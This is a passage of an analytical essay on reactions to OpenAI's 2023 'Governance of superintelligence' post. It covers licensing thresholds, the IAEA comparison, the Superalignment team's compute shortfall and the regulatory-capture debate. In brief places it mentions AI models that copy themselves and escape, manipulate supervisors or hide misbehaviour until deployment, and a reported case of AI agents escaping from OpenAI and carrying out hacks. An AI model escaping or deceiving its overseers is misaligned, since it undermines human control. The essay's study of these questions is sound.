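# How OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" was received: safety commentators, critics of regulatory capture and the press

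## What OpenAI proposed in May 2023

OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post of about 800 words, on its website on 22 May 2023. Three of the company's founders signed it: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. They proposed that an international authority should eventually inspect projects trying to build AI far more capable than people, and that weaker AI should stay free of such controls. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had been available to the public for six months, and GPT-4, the company's most advanced model, for ten weeks. The European Union was drafting an AI law, and a US Senate subcommittee had just held the first of a planned series of hearings on rules for AI.

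### The post in order

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They did not define superintelligence further, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out at the time. Their forecast was more concrete: within ten years, it was conceivable that AI systems would outdo experts in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of the day. This was a weak claim with no probability attached, but it put the possibility as early as 2033.

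OpenAI expected superintelligent systems to be more powerful than any earlier technology, in both their benefits and their harms. The possible harms included existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. OpenAI argued that society cannot wait for harm of that kind before acting, and gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier cases. It then made three proposals, which it called its "initial thinking".

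One proposal was coordination among the leading developers, to keep the work safe and give society time to absorb the results. Major governments could set up a joint project that included many of the existing efforts. Or the developers could agree to limit how much capability at the frontier, the highest level anyone has reached so far, grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. OpenAI had raised a similar idea in February 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to slow the growth of the computing power they use to train new models. The May version limits capability instead, which is closer to what people worry about but much harder to write into an agreement. Computing power can be measured in chips and hours, but there was no accepted unit of capability, and the post doesn't offer one.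 On individual companies, the post says only that they should meet an extremely high standard of responsibility.

The best-known proposal was for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes into weapons. The new authority would oversee "any effort" above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer complied with safety standards, restrict how widely it deployed a system and dictate levels of security. OpenAI gave only the IAEA's name and a link, and did not explain how far the comparison was meant to go. The IAEA makes its inspection agreements with states, whereas the efforts OpenAI described were, in practice, those of companies in 2023.

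OpenAI thought this was feasible because large training runs are hard to hide. They use a great deal of computing power and electricity, and an inspector can track both. In the post's rough order of events, companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the practices that an authority might later require, and individual countries would then put them into law. OpenAI wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to national governments.

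The last of the three proposals, which is two sentences long, is that humanity needs the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. "Governance of superintelligence" called this an open research question on which OpenAI and others were working hard. Most of that work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The regime was therefore meant to enforce safety standards for a kind of system that, as the paper openly acknowledged, nobody yet knew how to make safe.

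The next section, "What's not in scope", drew as much comment as anything else in the post. In it, OpenAI says that companies and open-source projects (those that release a model's trained weights for anyone to download, run and modify) should be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". A licence here is official permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases a model. Oddly, OpenAI mentions licences nowhere else in the post, not even in its list of the authority's powers, so readers learn that they are part of the plan only from this exemption for weaker models.

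"Governance of superintelligence" gave two reasons for the exemption. It said the risks of existing systems seemed about as large as those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. It also argued that applying similar standards to technology far below the bar would draw attention away from the really dangerous systems. By this reasoning, GPT-4 and OpenAI's other products at the time were exempt.

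OpenAI argued that the most powerful systems, by contrast, should have strong public oversight. It wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, with individual users having a lot of control within those bounds. OpenAI did not know how to design a mechanism for this and said it would experiment. An earlier passage lets each country decide what an AI may say. It isn't obvious how the two proposals fit together, since a worldwide decision on bounds would presumably cover some of the same ground.

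"Governance of superintelligence" closes by asking why anyone should build the technology, given the dangers. It argues that superintelligence will lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth and help on problems people have not solved alone, and that early signs of this are visible in education, creative work and personal productivity. It also argues that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are working on it, and it lies on the path the technology is already taking. Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail, so the post concludes that "we have to get it right."

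### What the post left open

The scheme depends mostly on the threshold, but "Governance of superintelligence" does not set one. It does not specify whether the threshold should be defined by capability or computing power, which tests or what quantity would mark it, who would choose it, or whether it would change over time. A threshold based on computing power would probably have to change, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. The wording is also slightly inconsistent, since the authority would oversee "efforts" above a threshold while the exemption covers "models" below one. A company with a superintelligence project and a popular chatbot could fall on both sides.

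"Governance of superintelligence" also says little about enforcement. The authority could restrict deployment, but the post names no penalty for a developer that fails an inspection, and no power to halt a training run or take away a model. It doesn't address what would happen if a country refused to let inspectors in. It says the world would "likely" need such a body "eventually", but gives no date for that or for the voluntary and national steps before it.

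"Governance of superintelligence" is about 800 words long, too short to set out a treaty. But Altman had been more definite on several of these points when he testified under oath six days earlier.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows Altman testifying beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry's methods. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

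At a Senate hearing the week before OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence", Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. He would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild, and require audits by independent experts. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must license any nuclear power plant built in the United States, and asked whether an AI agency should be able to put a company out of business. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman answered. The post did not include this penalty, which Altman had endorsed at least for a national regulator.

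He also cited the IAEA as proof that countries had done this sort of thing before. He admitted that calling for a global body sounded naive, but he thought the chip supply chain made it workable. Because there were few competitive processors and the United States had power over the companies involved, he said, it might be able to set standards that other countries would have to join. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he listed the IAEA among the agencies of which this was true. He told the witnesses that companies would "run circles" around a new agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

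Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold for licensing would be an amount of computing power, which might have to go up or down. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to draw up but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he stressed that he was speaking off the cuff and gave two: a model that can persuade or manipulate people to change what they do or believe, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. Either ability might well arrive long before superintelligence. Yet he also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. It is hard to extract one threshold from these answers, but it seems to be lower than the one in the post and still above the products then on sale.

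Altman (2023), in the prepared statement *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, had asked for something slightly softer, "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities" and incentives to comply. He wanted a broad range of experts to keep the standards up to date, and he asked policymakers to examine intergovernmental oversight. The threshold was still unsettled a month after the post, when Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied to senators' written questions on 22 June. He compared AI licences to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security. He said there were "many open questions", including how to define the models in question and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

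Marcus, like Altman, supported a licensing agency, but he also wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration performs for drugs. That review would have covered chatbots like GPT-4, which Altman's licences would not. Montgomery wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk. She at first told Graham that she saw no need for a new agency, but softened her position somewhat when Senator Cory Booker raised the question again. Booker was worried about how few companies controlled the technology. Altman replied that only a small number would ever be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also a benefit, since there would be fewer developers to watch closely.

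### The authors' month, and the people they thanked

After Washington, Altman went to Europe on what Courthouse News described as a world tour to meet officials and promote his company. OpenAI published the post that week. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned law, as Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (2023). He had taken this back by that Friday, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Brockman was making the post's case in San Francisco. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023) quotes him telling a conference that it was time to think about the "logical conclusion" of AI research, beyond general intelligence.

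The post's acknowledgements list Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Anna Makanju, John Schulman, Helen Toner and Wojciech Zaremba. Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and in November 2023 she voted to dismiss Altman. Lovely noted in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that she and Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss him, had also reviewed drafts of the February post. At least one of the people who removed Altman therefore had some hand in how the company wrote about these questions in public.

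### Regulatory capture

Much of the criticism of the post relies on the idea of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, rather than the public. This need not involve bribery or even bad faith, because the cost of compliance can be enough to keep smaller competitors out. Suppose a licence costs ten million dollars a year in audits, lawyers and security staff. A company with revenue of a billion dollars would spend one per cent of it on the licence. A start-up with revenue of five million could not afford it, so it would sell itself, stay small or never begin, leaving the established company with one fewer rival. Marcus told the senators that this was an obvious danger of a new agency: the government would appear to act, little would change, and the burden would keep "the little players" out. Altman had just given a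 similar warning against rules that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he has denied wanting anything else.

### Three kinds of response

Commentators concerned with AI safety mostly welcomed the post, though many thought it lacked substance. Critics of regulatory capture saw the licences and thresholds as a way for the leading companies to shut out rivals, especially open-source developers. Several writers in the press focused on the exemption, saying that OpenAI wanted strict rules for systems that did not exist but no such rules for the ones it was selling.

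## How AI safety commentators judged the proposal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and takes the risk of human extinction from it very seriously, reviewed the post three days after it appeared. In *AI #13* (2023), he reprinted it in full and judged it, with some exceptions, "about as good as such a document could reasonably be expected to be". He liked that OpenAI wanted to regulate large training runs, which he thought were the only choke point available, while leaving people free to experiment with weaker models. He called the framework an excellent place to begin and didn't think it was a bid for regulatory capture.

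Mowshowitz had significant objections, though. OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence, but he also expected a reason to believe that the company could manage the danger, and he found none. He also saw no acknowledgement of how hard the technical problem is, or that its difficulty should affect the decision to build at all. When OpenAI admitted that it could not yet design a democratic mechanism, he replied that nobody knew how to design a control mechanism of any kind, and that this was perhaps more important to notice.

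OpenAI had called the safety of superintelligence an open research question, but readers could not tell whether it meant one that a good team could answer in a few years or one that might stay open for a century. Joe Zimmerman, one of several people Mowshowitz quotes, asked what would happen if present-day humans could not solve the problem. He wanted a better plan than "try to solve it anyway".

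Mowshowitz also wanted more concrete detail. The writer Brian Chau argued that OpenAI had to be extremely specific if it wanted limits on development, because he expected the US government to default to its approach to medicine, subsidising research and restricting what reaches the public. He thought this approach would destroy AI's economic benefits and do nothing to prevent AGI. Mowshowitz thought Altman had been clear enough that he wanted to restrict the training of large new models and allow new uses of small ones.

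A researcher who posts as Davidad proposed a threshold of roughly 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, counting all the computation behind any single number in a system. By his reckoning, GPT-3 fell below this threshold and GPT-4 above it. OpenAI had exempted GPT-4, so people who favoured a high threshold could still disagree about whether it should cover the most important product on the market.

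As far as Mowshowitz could tell, nobody was writing any of this into a bill, which he called "dropping the ball on a massive scale". He tentatively planned to have Balsa, his tiny policy organisation with one employee about to start, look into drafting the language. His complaint was about everyone, but OpenAI had far more money and staff than Balsa and published its post without a draft bill.

### Whether anyone could stop superintelligence

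OpenAI's claim that superintelligence would be very hard to stop annoyed safety-minded readers more than anything else in the post. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, mocked it as coming from someone "currently building the thing right in front of you with his own hands". Mowshowitz said that, to the extent the claim was true, it was largely OpenAI's fault.

These complaints are about responsibility, and they don't show that the claim is false, since OpenAI could have started a race that nobody can now stop. Mowshowitz had a better argument, about the standard of proof. OpenAI had objected that even a global surveillance regime "isn't guaranteed to work". He answered that if the default path will probably kill everyone, people shouldn't demand a guarantee from the alternative, and should consider it even if it requires great sacrifices. The strength of this argument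 depends on how likely catastrophe is. Worldwide surveillance looks clearly unjustified at a one per cent risk and well worth accepting at fifty per cent, but OpenAI gave no estimate.

On LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, readers took up the same passage in a thread titled *“Governance of superintelligence” by OpenAI* (2023). One could not work out what the authors thought was feasible. They had proposed coordination between laboratories and an international inspectorate, neither of which looks like global surveillance, but then seemed to say that only surveillance would work. This reader worried that they might oppose efforts to stop dangerous AI altogether. Another suggested that by "stopping" the authors meant stopping forever, rather than slowing down, regulating or pausing.

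That is probably the right reading, since OpenAI had suggested limiting how much capability could grow each year. The commenter added that nearly everyone agreed on this, which was too strong, or at least became so. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for preventing the development of both AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead.

Even on this reading, the argument has a gap, because inspectors who could track down large projects, as OpenAI hoped, could presumably also find one that broke a ban. A permanent ban gets harder to enforce as the cost of building superintelligence falls, because inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips. But the authority OpenAI proposed would have the same trouble finding unlicensed projects, and this would matter just as much unless an unlicensed superintelligence were safer than a prohibited one.

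### The argument from compute overhang

Another LessWrong reader found it "bonkers crazy" that OpenAI thought the best it could do was to keep making AI as capable as possible, as fast as possible. A joke followed that OpenAI's reasoning was elegant but unintuitive, and too long to fit in the margin. One commenter then tried to explain the reasoning.

The defender, who called OpenAI's logic "obviously self-serving, but actually pretty solid", relied on the idea of compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that nobody has yet used to train as capable a model as it would allow. If developers stopped enlarging their models for five years while factories kept making chips, whoever started again could jump straight to a much more powerful model, perhaps to AGI at the first attempt, with no public discussion beforehand and little work on alignment. If developers instead used the chips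 as they arrived, the steps would be smaller and people would have time to react. OpenAI had made a version of this argument in its February post. The defender added that language models might be the easiest kind of AGI to align, since people can give them goals in plain English and read at least a summary of their reasoning. Slowing them down could allow a worse kind of AGI, agents trained by trial and error, to be developed first.

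A critic answered that the excitement over large models was making the overhang worse. Chipmakers had begun designing hardware for them, and developers had published many of the tricks needed to train them. The critic argued that someone worried about sudden progress would have left the hardware and knowledge barriers in place and given out fewer hints. The critic also doubted that most of a language model's reasoning happens in the text it writes. If it doesn't, reading that text is a weaker safeguard than the defender hoped.

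The defender replied by conceding that everyone's odds of survival would be much better if all developers went far slower, but argued that one company's withdrawal would slow things only slightly and that someone else, nearly as competent, would take over. The defender considered regulation different because adequate rules would slow everyone.

Given this concession, the overhang argument may excuse a company for staying in the race while there is no agreement, but it isn't a reason to oppose one. If anything, it suggests a danger in OpenAI's proposed yearly limit, since unused chips could accumulate while the limit held and allow a very large jump if it collapsed. Nobody in the thread estimated how large that jump would be or how much OpenAI had contributed to the growth in chips, so it is hard to say who was right.

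### Nuclear weapons and large corporations

One LessWrong commenter rejected the post's nuclear analogy, arguing that a nuclear weapon can kill millions even if everybody has one, because a defensive bomb doesn't cancel out an offensive one. The commenter thought that if everybody had an AI, the others could resist one that malfunctioned, at least if their values differed enough that they didn't band together. The commenter therefore wanted to spread the technology widely, perhaps through the joint international project that OpenAI had suggested.

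The reply was that this assumes aligned systems can be built almost as quickly and cheaply as unaligned ones and do nearly as much. If they can't, wide distribution produces a world full of unaligned systems that outcompete the aligned ones. The commenter pointed out that alignment sometimes makes a system more useful, as when training made ChatGPT more useful than the raw model underneath. The other side did not expect such training to work on agents that understood their own situation. By this point the argument had largely moved on from the IAEA. Both sides thought the choice between concentrating AI and spreading it depended on how hard alignment is.

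On the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters argued over OpenAI's comparison of future AI systems to a very large corporation. One reader called it a euphemism and wondered why OpenAI hadn't spoken of thousands of years of progress arriving quickly. An OpenAI employee who had given feedback on the draft replied that it wasn't a euphemism. The employee didn't love the analogy but saw it as one of many ways to try to convey the stakes, since large corporations are very powerful and most people would find it crazy that computers might soon match them. The employee also argued that a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons is hardly playing it down.

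The reader was not convinced, and did not believe that the authors themselves thought this was a reasonable description of superintelligence. Altman had left a similar impression at the Senate by focusing on weaker AI and sometimes avoiding existential risk. A third participant, who had worked in corporate research for many years, agreed with the employee that the comparison was accurate. Once an AI can do one researcher's job, a company can make a hundred copies and run them day and night.

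The complaint about comparing superintelligence to a corporation is partly right. Governments already know how to tax, sue and break up corporations, and the comparison doesn't convey what it would be like to deal with something much cleverer than any person. But "euphemism" seems too harsh for a post that mentions existential risk in its second paragraph.

### Whether OpenAI meant it, and whether it was enough

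Safety-minded readers mostly separated the question of whether the authors were sincere from whether their plan would work. Mowshowitz took the proposals at face value but still thought OpenAI had given no grounds for confidence. One LessWrong commenter believed OpenAI was genuinely trying to do the right thing but was torn between safety and wanting to stay near the front of the field, where it thought it could do the most good.

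An opponent said that OpenAI never seemed to give up any of its lead in exchange for anything, and asked why it hadn't offered to start limiting growth together with other laboratories in the meantime. Someone replied that a for-profit company can't announce limits on its own future business, and that competitors would overtake it if it did. This is plausible, but it's an odd defence of "Governance of superintelligence", which called for companies to begin voluntarily.

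The critic of the overhang argument had also said that OpenAI could show good faith by committing substantial effort to something other than capabilities. A single alignment result that much of the staff had worked on would count, as would real progress in understanding the models' inner workings. Six weeks after the post, OpenAI appeared to be doing what the critic had asked.

### The Superalignment team

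On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work on the May post's third proposal, developing the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) was much blunter than the May post. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that the company had no way to control one. Existing methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are.

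OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. AI tools would help people evaluate work too difficult for them to check alone. Other tools would search the model for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI aimed to solve alignment within four years, and said a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers. Relying on an AI to solve alignment before anyone knows how to align it is obviously circular, but OpenAI hoped people could still check a system of roughly human ability. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* (2023), thought the company should stop instead.

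OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. That was a lot, but the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all six said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, or whether most of it might come in the final year. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got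 worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though one said it had been there from the start. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a later *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between one and two per cent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. One or two per cent of all OpenAI's computing power is not directly comparable with the promised fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. But Kahn's sources used the July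 2023 measure, and by that measure too the team got far less than promised.

In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was still doing so, and that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company. NDTV reported that Altman repeated this on 1 August. The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, because it said that many teams would contribute. However, it also said that the 20 per cent was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety. For example, work to stop ChatGPT from giving out dangerous instructions would count under the 2024 version but not the 2023 one.

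By August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, who was interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). The next month William Saunders, another former employee, told the Senate that the Superalignment team had been left to "figure it out as we went along". In his written testimony, Saunders (2024) doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time and said that the whole industry had the same incentives to hurry.

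### Alignment at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI continued alignment research after it disbanded the Superalignment team. An employee who posts as roon said in April 2026 that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power. Its members look for deceptive behaviour in models, train them to confess to misconduct and supervise their written reasoning. According to roon, this work is as much about existential safety as the Superalignment team's was.

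Mowshowitz accepted that the work was good and worth doing. He thought it mostly improved present and near-future systems, in the hope that the methods would carry over to much stronger ones, and he saw no serious strategy for superintelligence. He had never thought this kind of research would lead to such a strategy, so his doubts don't depend on how much computing power the old team received. He also looked back on 2023 with some regret ("We did not know how good we had it") because OpenAI had then been far more willing to talk plainly about the danger.

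*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example of OpenAI's current approach. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring its whole course of action. Altman and Brockman had described this approach when Leike left in 2024, saying that OpenAI would test each new model closely and rely less on theory. It is sensible for failures that people can see and survive. But Saunders had told the Senate that the Superalignment team's job was to prepare for systems that could manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after deployment. A developer can't count on seeing those failures in time to pause.

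## The charge that licences and thresholds would protect the leading companies

Most safety-minded readers believed OpenAI was sincerely afraid of superintelligence, but critics of regulatory capture thought the fear was good for OpenAI's business whether or not it was sincere. Their argument goes back to the economist George Stigler, who wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture most likely, and AI meets them about as well as any industry: technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

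### How a licence could help OpenAI

Few legislators would require software companies to get a licence because chatbots make mistakes, but a licence looks like a modest request if the danger is human extinction. Such warnings can help the leading companies even if the people who give them are sincere. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they believed in the bans and the bootleggers because they made money from them. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman, shared a Planet Money story that cast the two of them in these roles.

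Once the licence exists, its cost burdens small companies most. A licence would also in effect ban open models if it required developers to watch for misuse, cut off users or withdraw a model. A company can do these things when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights.

Somebody also has to write the tests, and the people who know most about testing frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body to do this work. Industry would fund it and sit on it, alongside scientists and government. Such a body could favour its funders without anyone rigging it, because they will naturally recommend the procedures they already follow.

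A high threshold only partly solves the problem. It exempts start-ups with small models, but they posed little threat to OpenAI. A licensing requirement that applied near the frontier would still slow a more serious rival just as it was about to overtake OpenAI.

### Bryson, Ng and LeCun

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and regulation, responded to OpenAI in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* on 23 May 2023, the day after "Governance of superintelligence" came out. She paraphrased the offer as "give anyone like me a large burden I will also accept". She argued that the burden should help OpenAI more than hurt it, since OpenAI was already in the lead. In a later note she compared this to digging the "moat" that a leaked Google document had said the very large technology companies lacked.

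Bryson also thought OpenAI wanted to free weaker models from all product regulation, but OpenAI had asked to exempt them only from "the kind of regulation we describe here". When Joshua Wöhle, a reader, asked how a request for government regulation could be anti-government, she narrowed her charge to "anti liberal democracy".

The two most famous critics, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, spoke up five months later. They were criticising the wider campaign for licensing AI rather than responding to "Governance of superintelligence". That campaign included a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed in May 2023.

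Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford. According to OODA Loop, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of extinction. Business Insider (2023) presented the same interview more bluntly, as a claim that Big Tech was lying about some risks. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Ng called extinction talk and licensing "two bad ideas".

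Later that year, Ng gave US senators an alternative in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He compared a large AI model to a powerful electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate the devices rather than the motors. He wanted them to treat AI the same way and to set stricter requirements for products with more users. A company whose chatbot talks to 100 million people would have to be much more transparent than a research project with 100 test users, and it could handle the paperwork more easily.

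This is a serious alternative, and it would not have been lenient on OpenAI, because ChatGPT would have been near the top of the list. But it works badly for a system that is dangerous before its release, when it has no public reach. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) linked an unreleased model to hacks by AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI.

Ng would presumably reply that such cases don't amount to extinction. His Senate statement gave a sample estimate for the next century: a 0.1% chance that a leading system turns on humanity, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it and a 1% chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a chance of one in ten million. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was vanishingly small. If he is right, licences meant to reduce extinction risk have drawbacks and almost no benefits,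 and it is natural to ask who gains from them.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was harsher about motives. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he told the Financial Times on 19 October 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported that he blamed a "superiority complex" at companies that thought only they could be trusted with AI.

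Ten days later LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" in a post on X. (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Sutskever in place of Amodei.) He feared that regulation would end open AI and leave a few companies on the US West Coast and in China in control of everyone's information, harming democracy and cultural diversity. He accepted regulation of products but opposed regulation of research and development, which included OpenAI's proposal to inspect superintelligence projects.

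### The replies

Altman had already answered part of this charge in May, when he wrote that "regulatory capture is bad" and that regulators shouldn't interfere with models below the threshold, since open models and small start-ups were obviously important. He compared these to solar panels, which need little regulation, and AGI projects to nuclear plants. One defender, Alexey Guzey, argued that telling regulators not to hand you a monopoly would be a pretty stupid way to get one.

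Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, called the proposal "straightforwardly not the move for regulatory capture". He wrote that OpenAI might conceivably plan to lobby for a distorted version later, but that in his experience people rarely carry out such elaborate schemes.

I find this convincing about the text of the proposal but much less so about any law that might follow from it. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions in *AI #13*, conceded that regulations "always are twisted against entrants and towards insiders", whatever their intent, and expected some of that here. He was willing to accept it. He usually agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that heavy regulation favours big firms, but "in this one case I'm pretty into shutting out the little guy". If superintelligence could kill everyone, part of the purpose of regulating it is to have fewer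 developers.

Hassabis answered LeCun on 31 October, saying that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He listed present harms such as misinformation, as well as misuse by bad actors and, in the longer term, the difficulty of controlling AGI, and he didn't want discussion of regulation to start only on the eve of a disaster. These concerns explain why he wanted rules, but they don't address LeCun's prediction about who would be left in the market once the rules existed.

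Other executives' statements are better evidence on motives. If extinction talk were a Big Tech strategy, the heads of the biggest companies should have joined in, but most of them played down the danger. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought it overhyped. Elon Musk was the main exception. This is strong evidence against Ng's version of the charge, which was about large technology companies in general, but weaker evidence against a version limited to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

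Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, also defended those companies. He argued that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. That is at least a million times Ng's sample figure, though the survey question covered more outcomes. Alexander has shown fairly well that the fear is real, but companies can still profit from rules that others sincerely support, as bootleggers did when Baptists opposed drinking.

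The critics had interests as well. Meta gave away its Llama models, and The Decoder suggested that the company might want them to become a standard platform, like Google's Android on phones, and earn money from services around them. The Decoder also thought that LeCun, who could work almost anywhere, was probably saying what he believed. Ng runs several AI businesses. By July 2026 open models had very large backers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind a letter defending them, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed it later, which counts against the view that it aims to abolish open models.

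### A worked example: one line, several years

How much a threshold protects the leaders depends on where it is and whether it moves. Davidad's line of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is specific enough to try out. He sorted the models of the day like this:

| Below the line | Above the line |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, LLaMA, Dromedary, Stable Diffusion, AlphaFold 2 | GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude-Next |

The models above the threshold came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose Claude-Next was still only planned. Every open language model on the list was below it. In 2023, then, the threshold worked as Altman said a threshold should.

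However, LLaMA was not far below the limit. A common rule of thumb for training compute is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, over half the limit. In April 2024 Meta released a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well over the limit.

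Meta can afford lawyers to handle licensing, but Davidad's proposal would also apply to a student who spent a few hundred dollars adapting Llama 3. He wanted to count every operation in a model's history, so the operations Meta used to train Llama 3 would put the student's version over the threshold.

Even without inheritance, a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that 10<sup>24</sup> operations cost $4 million in 2023, that ten developers could afford this, and that every two years the price halves and the number who can afford it doubles. The last column below also assumes that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post about Hassabis's plan, attributes roughly that rate to the research group Epoch AI.

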